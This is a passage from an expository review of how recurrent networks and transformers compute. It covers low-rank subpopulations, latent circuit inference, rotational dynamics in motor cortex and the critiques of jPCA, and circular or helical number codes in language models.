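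Adding populations adds more such terms, just as adding hidden units lets a feedforward network represent more functions. Beiran and colleagues use this to prove that a rank-R network with a constant input and enough populations can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system dκ/dt = G(κ) as closely as desired over a finite range. G must be bounded and piecewise continuous, and the neurons' nonlinear function must not be a polynomial. The rank is the number of collective variables, whose possible dynamics depend on the populations.

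The theorem doesn't limit the number of populations, so it is a weaker argument for parts. A complicated rule might need as many populations as there are neurons, and a list of one-neuron populations is no shorter than the list of weights. Krohn and Rhodes's theorem has the same drawback. The small numbers in Dubreuil and colleagues' table are more informative than the population theorem because they came from trained networks and could have been large.

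But the task alone does not determine those numbers. One network, trained with different settings, solved the context-dependent task in another way, with three working populations and a fourth group of neurons that took no part. An analyst therefore has to find the populations in each network separately.

### Looking for subpopulations in recordings

Experimenters who record from brains usually know what neurons respond to but not how they are connected. This is a serious limitation because selectivity does not reliably reveal connectivity. Dubreuil and colleagues found that groups in the connectivity sometimes show up as groups in selectivity and sometimes do not. Selectivity can also suggest specialization that the circuit lacks. When they made the context inputs to a multisensory network five times stronger, some neurons acquired nonlinear mixed selectivity for context, as if they had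 a special role in switching. But silencing the neurons most selective for context did about as much damage as silencing random ones. *Finding clues to circuit structure in population dynamics and single-neuron selectivity* (2026) discusses newer circuit models, by Pezon and colleagues, that produce low-dimensional dynamics with selectivity ranging from ordered to fully random.

Gain is a better clue, and *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (Barbosa, Proville and colleagues, 2023) used it to look for subpopulations in rats. The rats heard a quarter-second sound that combined a high or low warble with a burst of noise from the left or right. In alternating blocks, they had to use either the pitch or the location to decide whether to lick for a reward. Activity in the primary auditory cortex carried both features in both contexts, but the relevant "go" sound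 produced additional activity along another axis.

A rank-one network trained on a similar task reproduced this geometry. Redrawing its weights worked only with at least three populations. Two of them each passed on one stimulus in one context, and the third did not change its gain. In the model, neurons with a lower firing rate had a higher gain, so each of the two switching populations fired less before the sound in the context where it was needed, a difference that an electrode can measure. Barbosa and colleagues then found a similar population structure in the rats' auditory cortex. The network had predicted a grouping that nobody had looked for in those recordings, so the match is considerably better evidence than a fit after the fact. The evidence is still correlational, and the equivalent of the intervention in the table above would be to silence one of the two groups in a rat.

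The more things a network has to do, the more it probably needs separate groups of units. Yang's *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* describes single networks trained on 20 tasks at once, whose units formed clusters. Márton and colleagues say that some of these clusters served several tasks, and suggest that similar tasks drew on the same cluster. They consider the choice between single-neuron roles and population dynamics a false dichotomy, because groups of units arise when the dynamics have to be flexible.

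### A small circuit beneath mixed responses

Parts need not be groups of neurons. They can also be patterns of activity that overlap on the same neurons, and Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, developed a method for finding a circuit made of such patterns. They assume that the activities y of all the neurons come from a much smaller set of nodes x:

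y = Qx, dx/dt = −x + f(wx + vu), z = rx.

Here u is the input and z is the behavioural output. The matrix w contains the connections between nodes, v contains the connections from the inputs, and r contains the output weights. The function f sets negative values to zero. Each column of Q is the pattern of activity across the neurons that corresponds to one node, and the columns are perpendicular to each other. A computer adjusts w, v, r and Q until the circuit matches both the recorded activity and the behaviour.

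Regression and similar methods also find axes on which activity correlates with colour, motion or choice, but they do not show how one variable affects another. In Langdon and Engel's circuit, activity on every axis has to follow from the connections. The axes also cannot be freely replaced with another set spanning the same space, because the nonlinear function f acts on each node separately. The neuron basis is special in an ordinary network for the same reason.

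They trained networks of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, on the colour-and-motion task. The units had the usual mixed selectivity, and the 2,500 possible connections between them had no obvious order. The fitted circuit had eight nodes, two each for context, direction of motion, colour and choice, and accounted for 96% of the variance in activity on test data. Red and rightward motion excited the node for a right choice, and green and leftward motion excited the node for a left choice. The colour-context node inhibited both motion nodes, and the motion-context node inhibited both colour nodes. Modellers used to build circuits like this by hand, before recordings of mixed selectivity made them look too simple.

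A good fit could still be misleading, especially since Langdon and Engel chose to use eight nodes and gave each one an identity through its input or output. The method therefore does not independently discover that the network has eight parts, but it does make predictions that can fail. If W is the connection matrix of the full network, an exact fit implies QᵀWQ = w, although the fitting procedure never uses W. Changing the connection from node j to node i corresponds to adding a multiple of q_i q_jᵀ to W, where q_i and q_j are columns of Q. This slightly alters connections throughout the network, in a pattern nobody would think to try without the circuit. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node, for example, should let colour influence decisions about motion. Langdon and Engel made such changes and report that the full network's behaviour changed as the small circuit predicted.

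The result identifies parts in a computation that had seemed to have none. These parts are patterns over units, so the result supports the weak claim and counts against the strong one. The circuit itself has at most 128 weights, but translating them into the activities of 50 units requires another 400 numbers in Q.

Langdon and Engel also fitted the circuit to the prefrontal recordings from monkeys and again found that the irrelevant signal was suppressed. Mante and colleagues had found little suppression in the same data. The difference may arise because an axis chosen for its correlation with colour can carry a colour signal that has no influence on the choice. In their artificial networks, where they could check by perturbation, Langdon and Engel found that methods without causal interactions were biased towards such irrelevant signals. Nobody has made the corresponding perturbation in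 the monkeys. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues' linear models also fit the monkey data, so there are now several accounts of it. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* applies latent circuit inference to networks with different activation functions and finds that the activation function biases which circuit a network develops.

### Why a manifold is not yet a mechanism

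Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) make the general case in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* that accounts of manifolds and accounts of circuits are inseparable. A manifold is the curve or surface in state space that the population's activity stays on. In their view, it describes the activity concisely but does not predict what an intervention will do unless it is linked to connectivity.

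Their best example is the fruit fly's sense of direction. The state of the relevant neurons lies on a ring, with one position for each direction the fly can face. In the fly, the ring is also visible in the tissue, where a bump of activity travels round a circular structure as the animal turns. Theorists had proposed more than 20 years earlier that neighbouring cells sustain the bump by exciting one another, that broad inhibition prevents a second bump, and that two further groups of cells push it clockwise or anticlockwise. Experimenters later confirmed each proposal. When they created an artificial bump with light, the existing one disappeared. Reconstructions of the wiring showed the mutual excitation and the lopsided connections of the cells that rotate the bump.

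The fly's compass is collective but also has parts. No single cell holds the bump in place, but the cells that carry it and the cells that turn it are different types. Only the wiring could establish this, because other circuits can produce the same ring. In models, structured inhibition between direction cells and rotation cells produces very similar dynamics without any local excitation. Mice also have a ring in state space, but their circuit is still unknown. Their direction cells are scattered, respond in more varied ways and have no known circular layout. Langdon and colleagues suggest that in such mixed systems the components may be patterns of activity that interact through low-rank connectivity, which is what latent circuit inference is meant to find.

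### Accuracy outside the low-rank core

The connectivity that remains after an analyst finds a few collective variables can be functional rather than noise, as Hawes and Nolan (2026) showed in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*. They trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning to control an agent on a linear track 200 units long. At each step the agent either stopped or moved forward by a random amount, and it earned a reward for stopping between positions 95 and 105. A signal marked this zone on half the trials, and on the others the network had to track the agent's position by adding up its speed.

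Most of the activity was low-dimensional. Activity along its two main directions formed a loop that corresponded to positions on the track. When Hawes and Nolan held this activity at its values for a place far from the reward, the agent never stopped. When they held it at its values for the reward zone or just before it, the agent stopped everywhere. By the standards of the previous section, two collective variables successfully explain the agent's behaviour.

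They then split the connection matrix into modes, which are rank-one pieces ordered by strength, and rebuilt the network from only the strongest. The first two modes were on average about five times stronger than the rest and carried the estimate of position. With five modes, the agent earned more than 75% of the rewards but stopped too often after the reward zone. It needed at least 224 modes to earn more than 99%. Low-rank networks fell further behind the full network when the agent moved at speeds it had not met in training. At half the usual speed, an agent with 128 modes earned no rewards on trials without the signal. At double speed, agents with low-rank networks stopped at the wrong places, and accurate first stops required more than 128 modes.

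Hawes and Nolan traced the difference to error correction. They let the agent move at a constant speed, changed the speed for a single step and compared the network's position estimate with the correct value. Even the full network's estimate was wrong at first, but the network corrected it on the next step. With only two modes, the error remained or changed into one whose size depended on position and speed. When they removed the connections from the weaker modes to either of the first two, rewards on unmarked trials soon fell to zero. Removing the connections into the weaker modes had almost no effect.

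A second task, in which agents navigated a two-dimensional maze, gave a similar result. Sixty-four modes restored the full reward, but position was still harder to decode than in the full network, and the agents took less efficient routes. After the speed changed, the error in the first mode stayed below 0.2 units of activity in the full network but exceeded 1.0 with two modes.

The many weak modes support the strong claim less than they first appear to. The correction seems diffuse, a sum of many small contributions, but Hawes and Nolan can state its role in one sentence. It may also depend on only a few variables, such as recent speed and present position, and need many modes because the rule relating them is complicated. Ordering modes by strength is one choice of basis, and nobody has shown that every other basis would need as many parts. Removing modes after training also shows what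 a particular network relies on, which may be more than the task requires. Dubreuil and colleagues, by contrast, trained their networks at low rank from the start.

The findings undermine the common practice of judging whether an explanation is complete by how much of the activity it captures. One direction of activity in the track network accounted for only 4.1% of the variance, but holding it constant cut performance on unmarked trials by 93%. A description that captured 95% of the variance could omit that direction. The first five modes also look much better at the training speeds than at new ones, so an analyst who tested them only at the training speeds would overestimate how much of the computation they explain.

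### Whether a subpopulation is a component

The motion population in the two-population network has a clear role. It passes motion information to the decision except when the colour context turns down its gain. The network also meets the three conditions for a successful description by parts. The same groups and rules hold in both contexts, an experimenter can silence one group without changing the covariances of the other, and the description needs only 71 numbers instead of several thousand.

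The objection to calling these groups parts is that a statistical pattern defines each group, so no neuron in it is special. An engineer can point to a particular gear or attention head, but the motion population would keep its role even if all its neurons were redrawn from the same distribution. It can also be unclear which group a neuron belongs to. Two subpopulations may have the same average weights and differ only in how those weights vary together. Their weight distributions then overlap, and a neuron near the centre could belong to either.

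Neither point seems to disqualify the group. Biologists treat a tissue as a part of an organ although its cells die and others replace them. An explanation can treat the group as a part if intervening on it has effects that intervening on a random set of the same size does not, and this is true in the context-dependent network. Uncertain membership also makes little difference, because neurons near the centre have small weights and contribute little to any of the coefficients.

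If subpopulations count as components, an explanation of the network has to include both the subpopulations and κ. The subpopulations are sets of ordinary neurons, so they exist in the neuron basis, but they communicate through κ, which is a sum over all the neurons. The weak claim also applies to fewer networks than the rank-one theory suggested, because networks that need several populations to pass the test do have parts at the level of neurons, though each part is larger than a single cell. Networks that pass with one population have no such parts.

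Whether the members of a group are interchangeable also has to be tested. In Hawes and Nolan's track network, neurons with similar firing and similar contributions to the main directions had very different effects on behaviour. Fewer than 2% of the neurons, chosen by those effects, were enough to shift where the agent stopped. Groups chosen by their contribution to the main directions had to be larger. For a network like that, population averages would leave out individual neurons that matter.

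## Rotating activity and how to tell whether it computes

The modulo-12 counter contained a plane whose two dimensions turned together, and no real linear change of basis could split it into smaller parts. If brains compute by rotation, some of their smallest parts will be planes like this one, not cells or groups of cells. *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2012) reported rotation in the motor cortex of monkeys, and other researchers have since looked for it in many brain areas. But a loop in a plot of population activity can arise in several ways, some of which involve no rotating computation.

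### Monkeys reaching for targets

Churchland and colleagues recorded from four monkeys that prepared a reach, waited for a cue and then moved. Some reaches were straight and others curved around barriers. The team recorded 469 neurons with single electrodes and another 364 signals with implanted arrays, which gave nine data sets, each with 27 to 108 kinds of reach.

Churchland and colleagues proposed that preparation sets the starting point of a dynamical system, and that activity then unfolds by a fixed rule. On the traditional view, by contrast, a motor neuron's firing represents something about the movement, such as the velocity of the hand. If they are right, the population state should turn in the same direction for every reach, even for reaches in opposite directions. The state did turn this way, for about one to one and a half cycles, although the reaches were not rhythmic.

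The rotation also explained a puzzle about single neurons. The correlation between a neuron's preferred reach during preparation and its preferred reach during movement averages nearly zero. In the rotating plane, however, the state at the end of preparation predicted the following states reasonably well.

### How jPCA finds a rotating plane

Churchland and colleagues found the plane with a method they named jPCA. They averaged each neuron's firing over repetitions of the same reach, then subtracted its average over all reaches at each moment, which leaves only the differences between reaches. Principal component analysis then picked out the six dimensions with the most variance. Finally, they fitted the rate of change of the remaining activity x with a linear rule,

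dx/dt = Mx,

in which M had to be skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. In two dimensions such a rule can only be

dx/dt = −ωy, dy/dt = ωx.

The distance from the centre never changes, because x(−ωy) + y(ωx) = 0. The eigenvalues, ±iω, are purely imaginary, so the activity rotates without growing or decaying. In six dimensions the eigenvalues come in three such pairs, each with its own plane, and jPCA ranks the planes by speed of rotation.

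A skew-symmetric matrix will always produce some rotation, so its fit has to be compared with the fit of an unrestricted M, which can also stretch and shrink the activity. For the monkeys, the restricted fit was nearly as good. A high ratio between the two fits does not imply a lasting oscillation, however. Suppose that activity spirals inwards:

dx/dt = −ax − ωy, dy/dt = ωx − ay.

The best skew-symmetric rule accounts for ω²/(ω² + a²) of the squared speed, and the unrestricted rule accounts for all of it. If a is 0.44ω, the ratio of the first share to the second is 0.84, even though the activity loses 94% of its amplitude in a single turn.

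The plane with the fastest rotation accounted for 28% of the variance on average, nearly as much as the second and third principal components together (29%), so the pattern jPCA found was not a minor one. Most data sets had two or three rotating planes, which together accounted for 50–70% of the variance.

The same analysis found no consistent rotation in simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity, in simulated neurons that combined several movement parameters, or in the monkeys' muscles. Faster reaches produced larger loops but not faster rotation. The largest eigenvalue was 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches compared with 9.8 for slow ones in one monkey, and 12.2 compared with 13.5 in another.

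Churchland and colleagues suggested that the cortex builds muscle commands out of rotations, as one can build a complicated sound from pure tones. The sum of two simulated rotations with fixed frequencies matched the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. Because each reach had its own amplitudes and phases, the match shows that the cortex could drive muscles this way but is weak evidence that it does.

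### Neurons that fire one after another

Two neurons that don't influence each other can also trace a loop. For example, if neuron 1 fires at exp(−t²) and neuron 2 at exp(−(t − 1)²), each has one bump of activity, and neuron 2's comes later.

| Time | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

With neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical, the state moves right from the origin, then up and to the left, then back down to where it started. A shared trigger with a longer delay for neuron 2 would be enough to produce this anticlockwise loop.

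Subtracting the average over conditions does not remove the loop. If both bumps are twice as tall for one reach as for another, the subtraction leaves a small copy of the loop for each reach. The copy for the smaller response is rotated by half a turn, but both copies still run anticlockwise.

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, argued that Churchland's result was of this kind. They took the 218 signals from one of his monkeys and sorted them by the time of peak firing, averaged over all 108 reaches. The order held, with some jitter, in individual reaches. When they averaged the early-, middle- and late-peaking thirds of the signals separately and plotted the three averages against one another, the curves resembled the jPCA loops.

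They then simulated 218 neurons that fired in sequence and had random response heights in each condition. With the usual subtraction, jPCA returned only noise. When they delayed the whole sequence by 150 milliseconds in half of the conditions, jPCA returned circles. When all the neurons peaked together, it returned no circles, with or without delays. The circles in these simulations therefore required a consistent firing order, but nothing specific to motor cortex.

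They also used linear regression to turn the recorded activity into a figure of eight, and the regression worked even on reaches left out of the fit. This comparison is less damaging because the regression had a separate weight for every neuron and only had to match a fixed function of time. By contrast, once the six dimensions have been chosen, jPCA must use 15 free parameters to predict the state's direction of movement from its current position in every condition.

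Lebedev and colleagues also objected that subtracting the average is arbitrary, since the rule is supposed to govern actual firing rates. But the subtraction is exactly right if dx/dt = Mx + u(t) and the outside input u(t) is the same for all reaches. The input then cancels, and the differences between reaches still obey M. Without the subtraction, the data may contain little more than one path shared by all reaches, which many rules could produce. How well this defence applies to motor cortex depends on how linear its dynamics are and whether its inputs are the same across reaches.

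### Waves and rotations

Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024) extended this argument in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*. They define a travelling wave as a peak of activity that passes along the neurons when they are sorted by firing time, whether or not they are neighbours in the brain. They show that such a wave is sufficient but not necessary for rotation in a single condition.

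A standard identity makes the connection plain for a wave that repeats. If neuron i fires at cos(ωt − φᵢ), then

cos(ωt − φᵢ) = cos φᵢ cos ωt + sin φᵢ sin ωt.

The left side describes a wave that reaches each neuron at its own phase φᵢ. The right side describes a point moving around a circle, read out through fixed weights. The thousand-unit counter is therefore also a travelling wave if we sort its units by preferred angle. Activity that is called a wave can still be a rotation, but calling it a rotation does not explain what moves it along.

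Rotation across many conditions takes more than a wave. Kuzmina and colleagues compared 59 recordings from five data sets, and a simple wave model fitted all of them well, including some in which the original researchers had reported no rotation. Whether the conditions turned together depended mostly on how the variation between conditions compared with the variation within them. (The good fits are not very surprising, because sorting responses by peak time tends to produce a diagonal band whatever the neurons are doing.)

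Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018), in *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, note that neurons in both regions are active during preparation and have complex responses during movement. Yet Kuzmina and colleagues list the supplementary motor area, which lies next to the areas Churchland studied, as one where activity does not rotate during reaching. Complex single-neuron responses are evidently not enough to make jPCA report a rotation.

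### A loop that runs through the arm

Even if the present state of the motor cortex reliably predicts the next one, the cause may lie outside the cortex. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, 2021) trained networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Each network had an input layer and an output layer, and received the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a delay of 50 milliseconds. In one task the networks had to return the arm to its place after a push, and in another they had to reach for a target.

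Activity in both layers rotated. Kalidindi and colleagues then trained new networks without connections between units in the same layer. Activity in these networks could change over time only in response to changes in their inputs. The networks controlled the arm well, though the time they took to reach a target varied more, and activity in their output layers still rotated.

| Activity | Skew-symmetric fit (R²) | Unrestricted fit (R²) | Ratio |
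|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, push | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Recurrent network, reach | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| No recurrent connections, push | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| No recurrent connections, reach | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Monkey motor cortex, push | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Monkey somatosensory and parietal cortex, push | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The ratio cannot distinguish a network that generates its own rotation from one that receives it from outside. In the networks without recurrent connections, the arm's position and velocity served as memory, and the joint signals themselves traced loops. The network and the arm together form a dynamical system, but an analyst who searched the network's weights would find no mechanism that sustains the rotation.

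The rotation also depended on the task. When the simulated arm had to follow a target moving at constant speed, the skew-symmetric fit of the recurrent network fell to 0.13.

Sensory feedback cannot fully explain the rotating activity during the monkeys' reaches. Churchland and colleagues pointed out that the neural state starts moving about 150 milliseconds before the hand does, and they analysed only the first 200 milliseconds. They left open whether the circuit responsible lies entirely in motor cortex or also runs through the spinal cord and deeper brain structures, so the rotating plane could belong to the motor system as a whole rather than to motor cortex alone.

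### What the controls rule out

The simplest control scrambles the data. In *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements*, Pandarinath, Gilja and colleagues (2015) looked for rotation in two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who moved a cursor with a finger. The first plane held 61% of the variance in one participant and 27% in the other. Because there were only eight targets, rotation was more likely to appear by chance than in the monkey experiments. The researchers therefore inverted the movement activity for a random half of the targets, separately for each electrode. This left each response as complex as before but destroyed the relations between electrodes, and most of the rotation disappeared.

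This control shows that jPCA does not find rotation in every set of complicated responses, but it does not rule out a firing sequence as the source of the rotation. Kuzmina and colleagues report that Michaels and colleagues found rotation in simulated neurons that only represented movement, and that the original shuffles did not distinguish these neurons from a dynamical system.

Elsayed and Cunningham developed a stricter control in 2017. Their method generates surrogate data with the same covariances as the recording but no further structure, so the surrogates are as smooth over time, as broadly tuned to the conditions and as correlated between neurons as the real data. Kalidindi and colleagues used this method on their networks. For the recurrent network that resisted a push, the skew-symmetric fit was 0.55, compared with 0.27 for the median surrogate. Those simpler properties would therefore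 be expected to produce about half the apparent rotation.

The networks without recurrent connections also had higher skew-symmetric fits than their surrogates. The recurrent network in the tracking task did too, although its fit was only 0.13. Passing the test is evidence that a rotation is more than a by-product of smooth and correlated responses, but it doesn't show how strong the rotation is or what drives it.

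Another approach is to test whether position in the plane predicts behaviour. In *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding the plane with the most consistent direction of turning, without first averaging trials. On single trials of one monkey reach, the average turning was 0.89 times as large as its variation between trials, compared with 0.05 times for jPCA. They then applied the method to activity across the cortex of 25 resting mice. The resulting plane accounted for only 0.6% of the variance, but the state in that plane when a tone sounded predicted whether a mouse would pull a lever. The relation was about three times as steep as in the plane of the first two principal components, and near the top of the range for 2,000 random planes.

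This is better evidence that the rotation plays a role than a loop in a plot would be, because the researchers chose the plane from resting activity, without any information about the task. But it is still a correlation. To show that the rotation computes something, an experimenter would have to push the state to a different phase and find that it kept rotating from there and that the behaviour changed to match.

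### Turning a sensation into a memory

Rotation may also reduce interference between sensory information and memory by turning sensory codes into memory codes, as Libby and Buschman proposed in 2021.

A two-dimensional example shows how rotation can preserve the order of two sounds. Each sound is high (s = 1) or low (s = −1) and adds (s, 0) to a state that starts at (0, 0). Without rotation, "high then low" and "low then high" both end at (0, 0), so the state doesn't record which came first. If the state makes a quarter turn after the first sound, it becomes (0, s₁), and the second sound takes it to (s₂, s₁), with each sound on its own axis. The rotation must then stop, because another quarter turn would give (−s₁, s₂), and a third sound would add to the same coordinate as the first.

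A quarter turn like this can happen without a rotating mechanism. Suppose one group of neurons fires in proportion to x + y and another in proportion to y − x. As (s, 0) becomes (0, s), the first group's activity is s before and after, while the second's changes from −s to s. Two independent groups, one that holds its response and one that reverses it, would take the state to the same place. Recordings from before and after the turn could not distinguish this from a true rotation, but recordings from halfway could, because x + y rises to 1.41s at the midpoint of a rotation and stays at s if the first group simply holds its response.

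### A shift register with four slots

More items need more dimensions. Karuvally and colleagues described in 2024 recurrent networks that hold a sequence as a travelling wave. A circular shift register does something similar in its simplest form. It has four slots, a, b, c and d, and at every step each item moves along by one:

a′ = d, b′ = a, c′ = b, d′ = c.

One update turns the contents (3, 1, 4, 2) into (2, 3, 1, 4), and four updates return any contents to their original order, so each eigenvalue must satisfy λ⁴ = 1. The eigenvalues are 1, i, −1 and −i.

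Each eigenvalue belongs to a pattern across the slots. The sum a + b + c + d never changes, which gives the eigenvalue 1. The alternating sum a − b + c − d reverses its sign at every step, which gives −1. The other two eigenvalues belong to a plane. With p = a − c and q = b − d, the update is

p′ = −q, q′ = p,

and this is a quarter turn. If the items are random and unrelated, the skew-symmetric part of the update acts on this plane alone, so jPCA would single it out.

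Yet every slot has a simple role, to hold one item and pass it on. The register also passes the exchange test that the modulo-12 counter failed. Copying a 7 from another run into slot a changes (3, 1, 4, 2) to (7, 1, 4, 2), and one step later the register holds (2, 7, 1, 4). The 7 has moved like any other item, and the rest are unaffected. So a system can have imaginary eigenvalues and a rotating plane and still have parts that are stable, separate and easy to describe.

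The slots and the patterns are two bases for the same update, so its eigenvalues do not determine which description is better. The patterns have the advantage that the sum, the alternating sum and the plane never influence one another. But the slots are preferable because of how the register connects to everything else. A new item enters at one slot and can be read from one slot, whereas every item is spread over all the patterns.

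Removing all activity outside the rotating plane distinguishes the register from the counter. The counter keeps its whole count, which lies in the plane, but the register loses most of its memory. It can no longer tell (3, 1, 4, 2) from (5, 6, 6, 7), for example, because both have p = −1 and q = −1. An experimenter who found a rotating plane in a network could run the same test. If the network still performed the task, the plane would be a good candidate for a component. If it failed, the rotation might be only part of a larger memory.

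Each slot could be a direction across a thousand neurons with mixed selectivity, rather than a single neuron. A register made of such slots would support the weak claim but not the strong one.

### Adding by attractors or by phase

Recurrent networks do not always count in a cycle by rotating their activity, even though the task seems to call for a circular code and some transformers place numbers on circles. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) describes 90 networks of 100 units, all trained on the same small task. Each network received three numbers, each of them 0, 1 or 2, as brief pulses at irregular times within a second. It had to output +1 if their sum was divisible by 3 and −1 otherwise. The networks differed in their nonlinear function, time constant, noise and random starting weights, and nothing in the training favoured oscillation.

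Some of them used a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state keeps travelling around without input. Each pulse pushed the state forwards or backwards along the loop by an amount that depended on the number but hardly on when the pulse arrived. In an ideal version, a 1 would shift the phase by 120 degrees and a 2 by 240. The shifts add up, and a total of 360 degrees brings the phase back to where it would have been without pulses. At the end of the trial, the states formed three clusters, one for each remainder.

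The steady rotation in these networks carries no information about the numbers, because it happens on every trial. The answer is encoded in how far the state is ahead of or behind where it would be in an undisturbed run. A jPCA plot would make the rotation obvious but would not identify the arithmetic. The experimenter identified it by intervening, giving pulses at every phase of the cycle and measuring the resulting shifts.

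Other networks had no such cycle. In one, the state came to rest at fixed points arranged in a hexagon, and pulses moved it around the hexagon. Another had a grid of fixed points, and each number moved the state across the grid in its own direction. A third had attractors along a line, and each pulse moved the state further along it. A line is an odd way to represent remainders, so this network may have kept the ordinary total, which is at most 6 for three numbers. Another network oscillated quickly and ended in nine clusters instead of three.

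The task alone does not determine how many subpopulations a network has or whether its activity rotates. However, the preprint cautions that the task is very simple and that harder versions might allow fewer solutions.

Behaviour can sometimes distinguish mechanisms that are equally accurate. Murray (2024), in *To attract or to oscillate*, compared networks that crossed a lattice of attractors with networks that shifted phase on a cycle, using a modular task based on the card game SET. The two mechanisms classified ambiguous stimuli differently and, when trained on only some of the stimuli, generalized to the rest at different rates. Murray already knew both mechanisms from the networks' internal activity. In an animal, such behavioural differences could favour one known candidate over another, but they could not reveal a mechanism nobody had thought of.

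## Curved codes and shared work among heads in transformers

Transformers can also add numbers by phase, without needing anything that keeps rotating. If each number is placed at an angle of 36 degrees times its value, ten steps make a full circle. Then 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These angles add up to 432 degrees, which is 72 degrees past a full circle. That is the angle for 2, the last digit of 12.

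A network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it needs the formulas for the sum of two angles α and β:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The point for 7 is (−0.31, −0.95) and the point for 5 is (−1, 0). The angle-addition formulas give (0.31, 0.95), the point for 2. Adding the coordinates instead gives (−1.31, −0.95), which lies at 216 degrees, halfway between the two original angles. Adding numbers represented on a circle therefore requires multiplication, which a transformer must do in attention or in the nonlinear functions of its MLP blocks.

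### From toy networks to language models

The idea comes from small networks trained only on modular addition. Ziming Liu and colleagues found circles of numbers in the networks that generalized well, as Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) recount in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Later studies identified two algorithms that use such circles. The "clock" algorithm follows the formulas above. The "pizza" algorithm starts from the halfway point and doubles its angle of 216 degrees, which gives 432 again.

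A circle with a period of ten can't distinguish 2 from 12, so a model needs more than that circle to add ordinary numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models place numbers on a generalized helix, which combines circles with a straight axis along which the numbers increase. They propose that the models use the clock algorithm to turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, and then read the answer from it. The same helices also described the outputs of influential heads and MLP blocks, and the inputs to individual neurons. Interventions gave strong evidence that the models use the helix for addition and subtraction, and showed that it also matters for multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic.

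### Features that need two dimensions

If a variable lies on a circle, the plane that contains the circle may be one component or two unrelated ones. Engels and colleagues propose a test. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits its coordinates into two sets, a and b, that meet either of two conditions:

- a and b are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names.
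- The values form a mixture of two kinds that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions because b is zero. A code with a separate axis for every breed of dog is an example.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either.

A circle can fail this test. Suppose the four seasons sit where a unit circle crosses the axes, and occur equally often. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each coordinate is 0.71 or −0.71 and all four combinations occur, so the circle consists of two independent yes-or-no features. The seven days of the week don't split this way. Independent coordinates would have to fill a rectangular grid, and because seven is prime, seven points can only do that in a single line, which is impossible on a circle.

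Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility, since real activity rarely meets the conditions exactly. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where mutual information is how much one reveals about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fits inside a thin band around some line. A feature is a good candidate for irreducibility if the first index is high and the second low. (If the weekdays were seven exact points, a band through two of them would already hold 29% of the inputs.)

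Both indices measure which activity occurs, but not how the network uses it. For example, with four counts instead of twelve, the rotating counter would be reducible, even though each coordinate's next value would still depend on the other. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical.

They searched for candidates with sparse autoencoders, which copy a model's activity x by way of a long list of feature activities z. The list is usually much longer than x, no entry can be negative, and most are zero for any one input. Each entry has a fixed direction dᵢ, and training minimizes

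‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ × (a penalty on the number of active features).

The first term of the autoencoder's training objective rewards accurate copies and the second rewards short descriptions. No single direction can reproduce a circle, so the autoencoder is likely to assign several similar directions to it. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped the directions by similarity and tested each group. In GPT-2 small, the groups for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century formed circles. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. The researchers do not know why they could interpret so few of the other groups.

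### Whether models compute with the weekday circle

GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle but cannot use it for arithmetic. On questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, it answered 8 of 49 correctly, about the same as guessing. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Both did better with months, where Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143.

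To test whether these two models use their circles, Engels and colleagues replaced the point for one day with the point for another and set all other activity at that token to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activity at that token. When they moved the point inside and outside Mistral's circle, the answer depended on the point's angle. The circle is therefore sufficient to give the model the question's starting day. The experiment does not show how the model then adds two days, and it removed any other copy of the day by design.

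*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study in which Sheridan Feucht and colleagues conclude that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Both findings could be right if the model stores the starting day on the circle and computes the sum in other directions.

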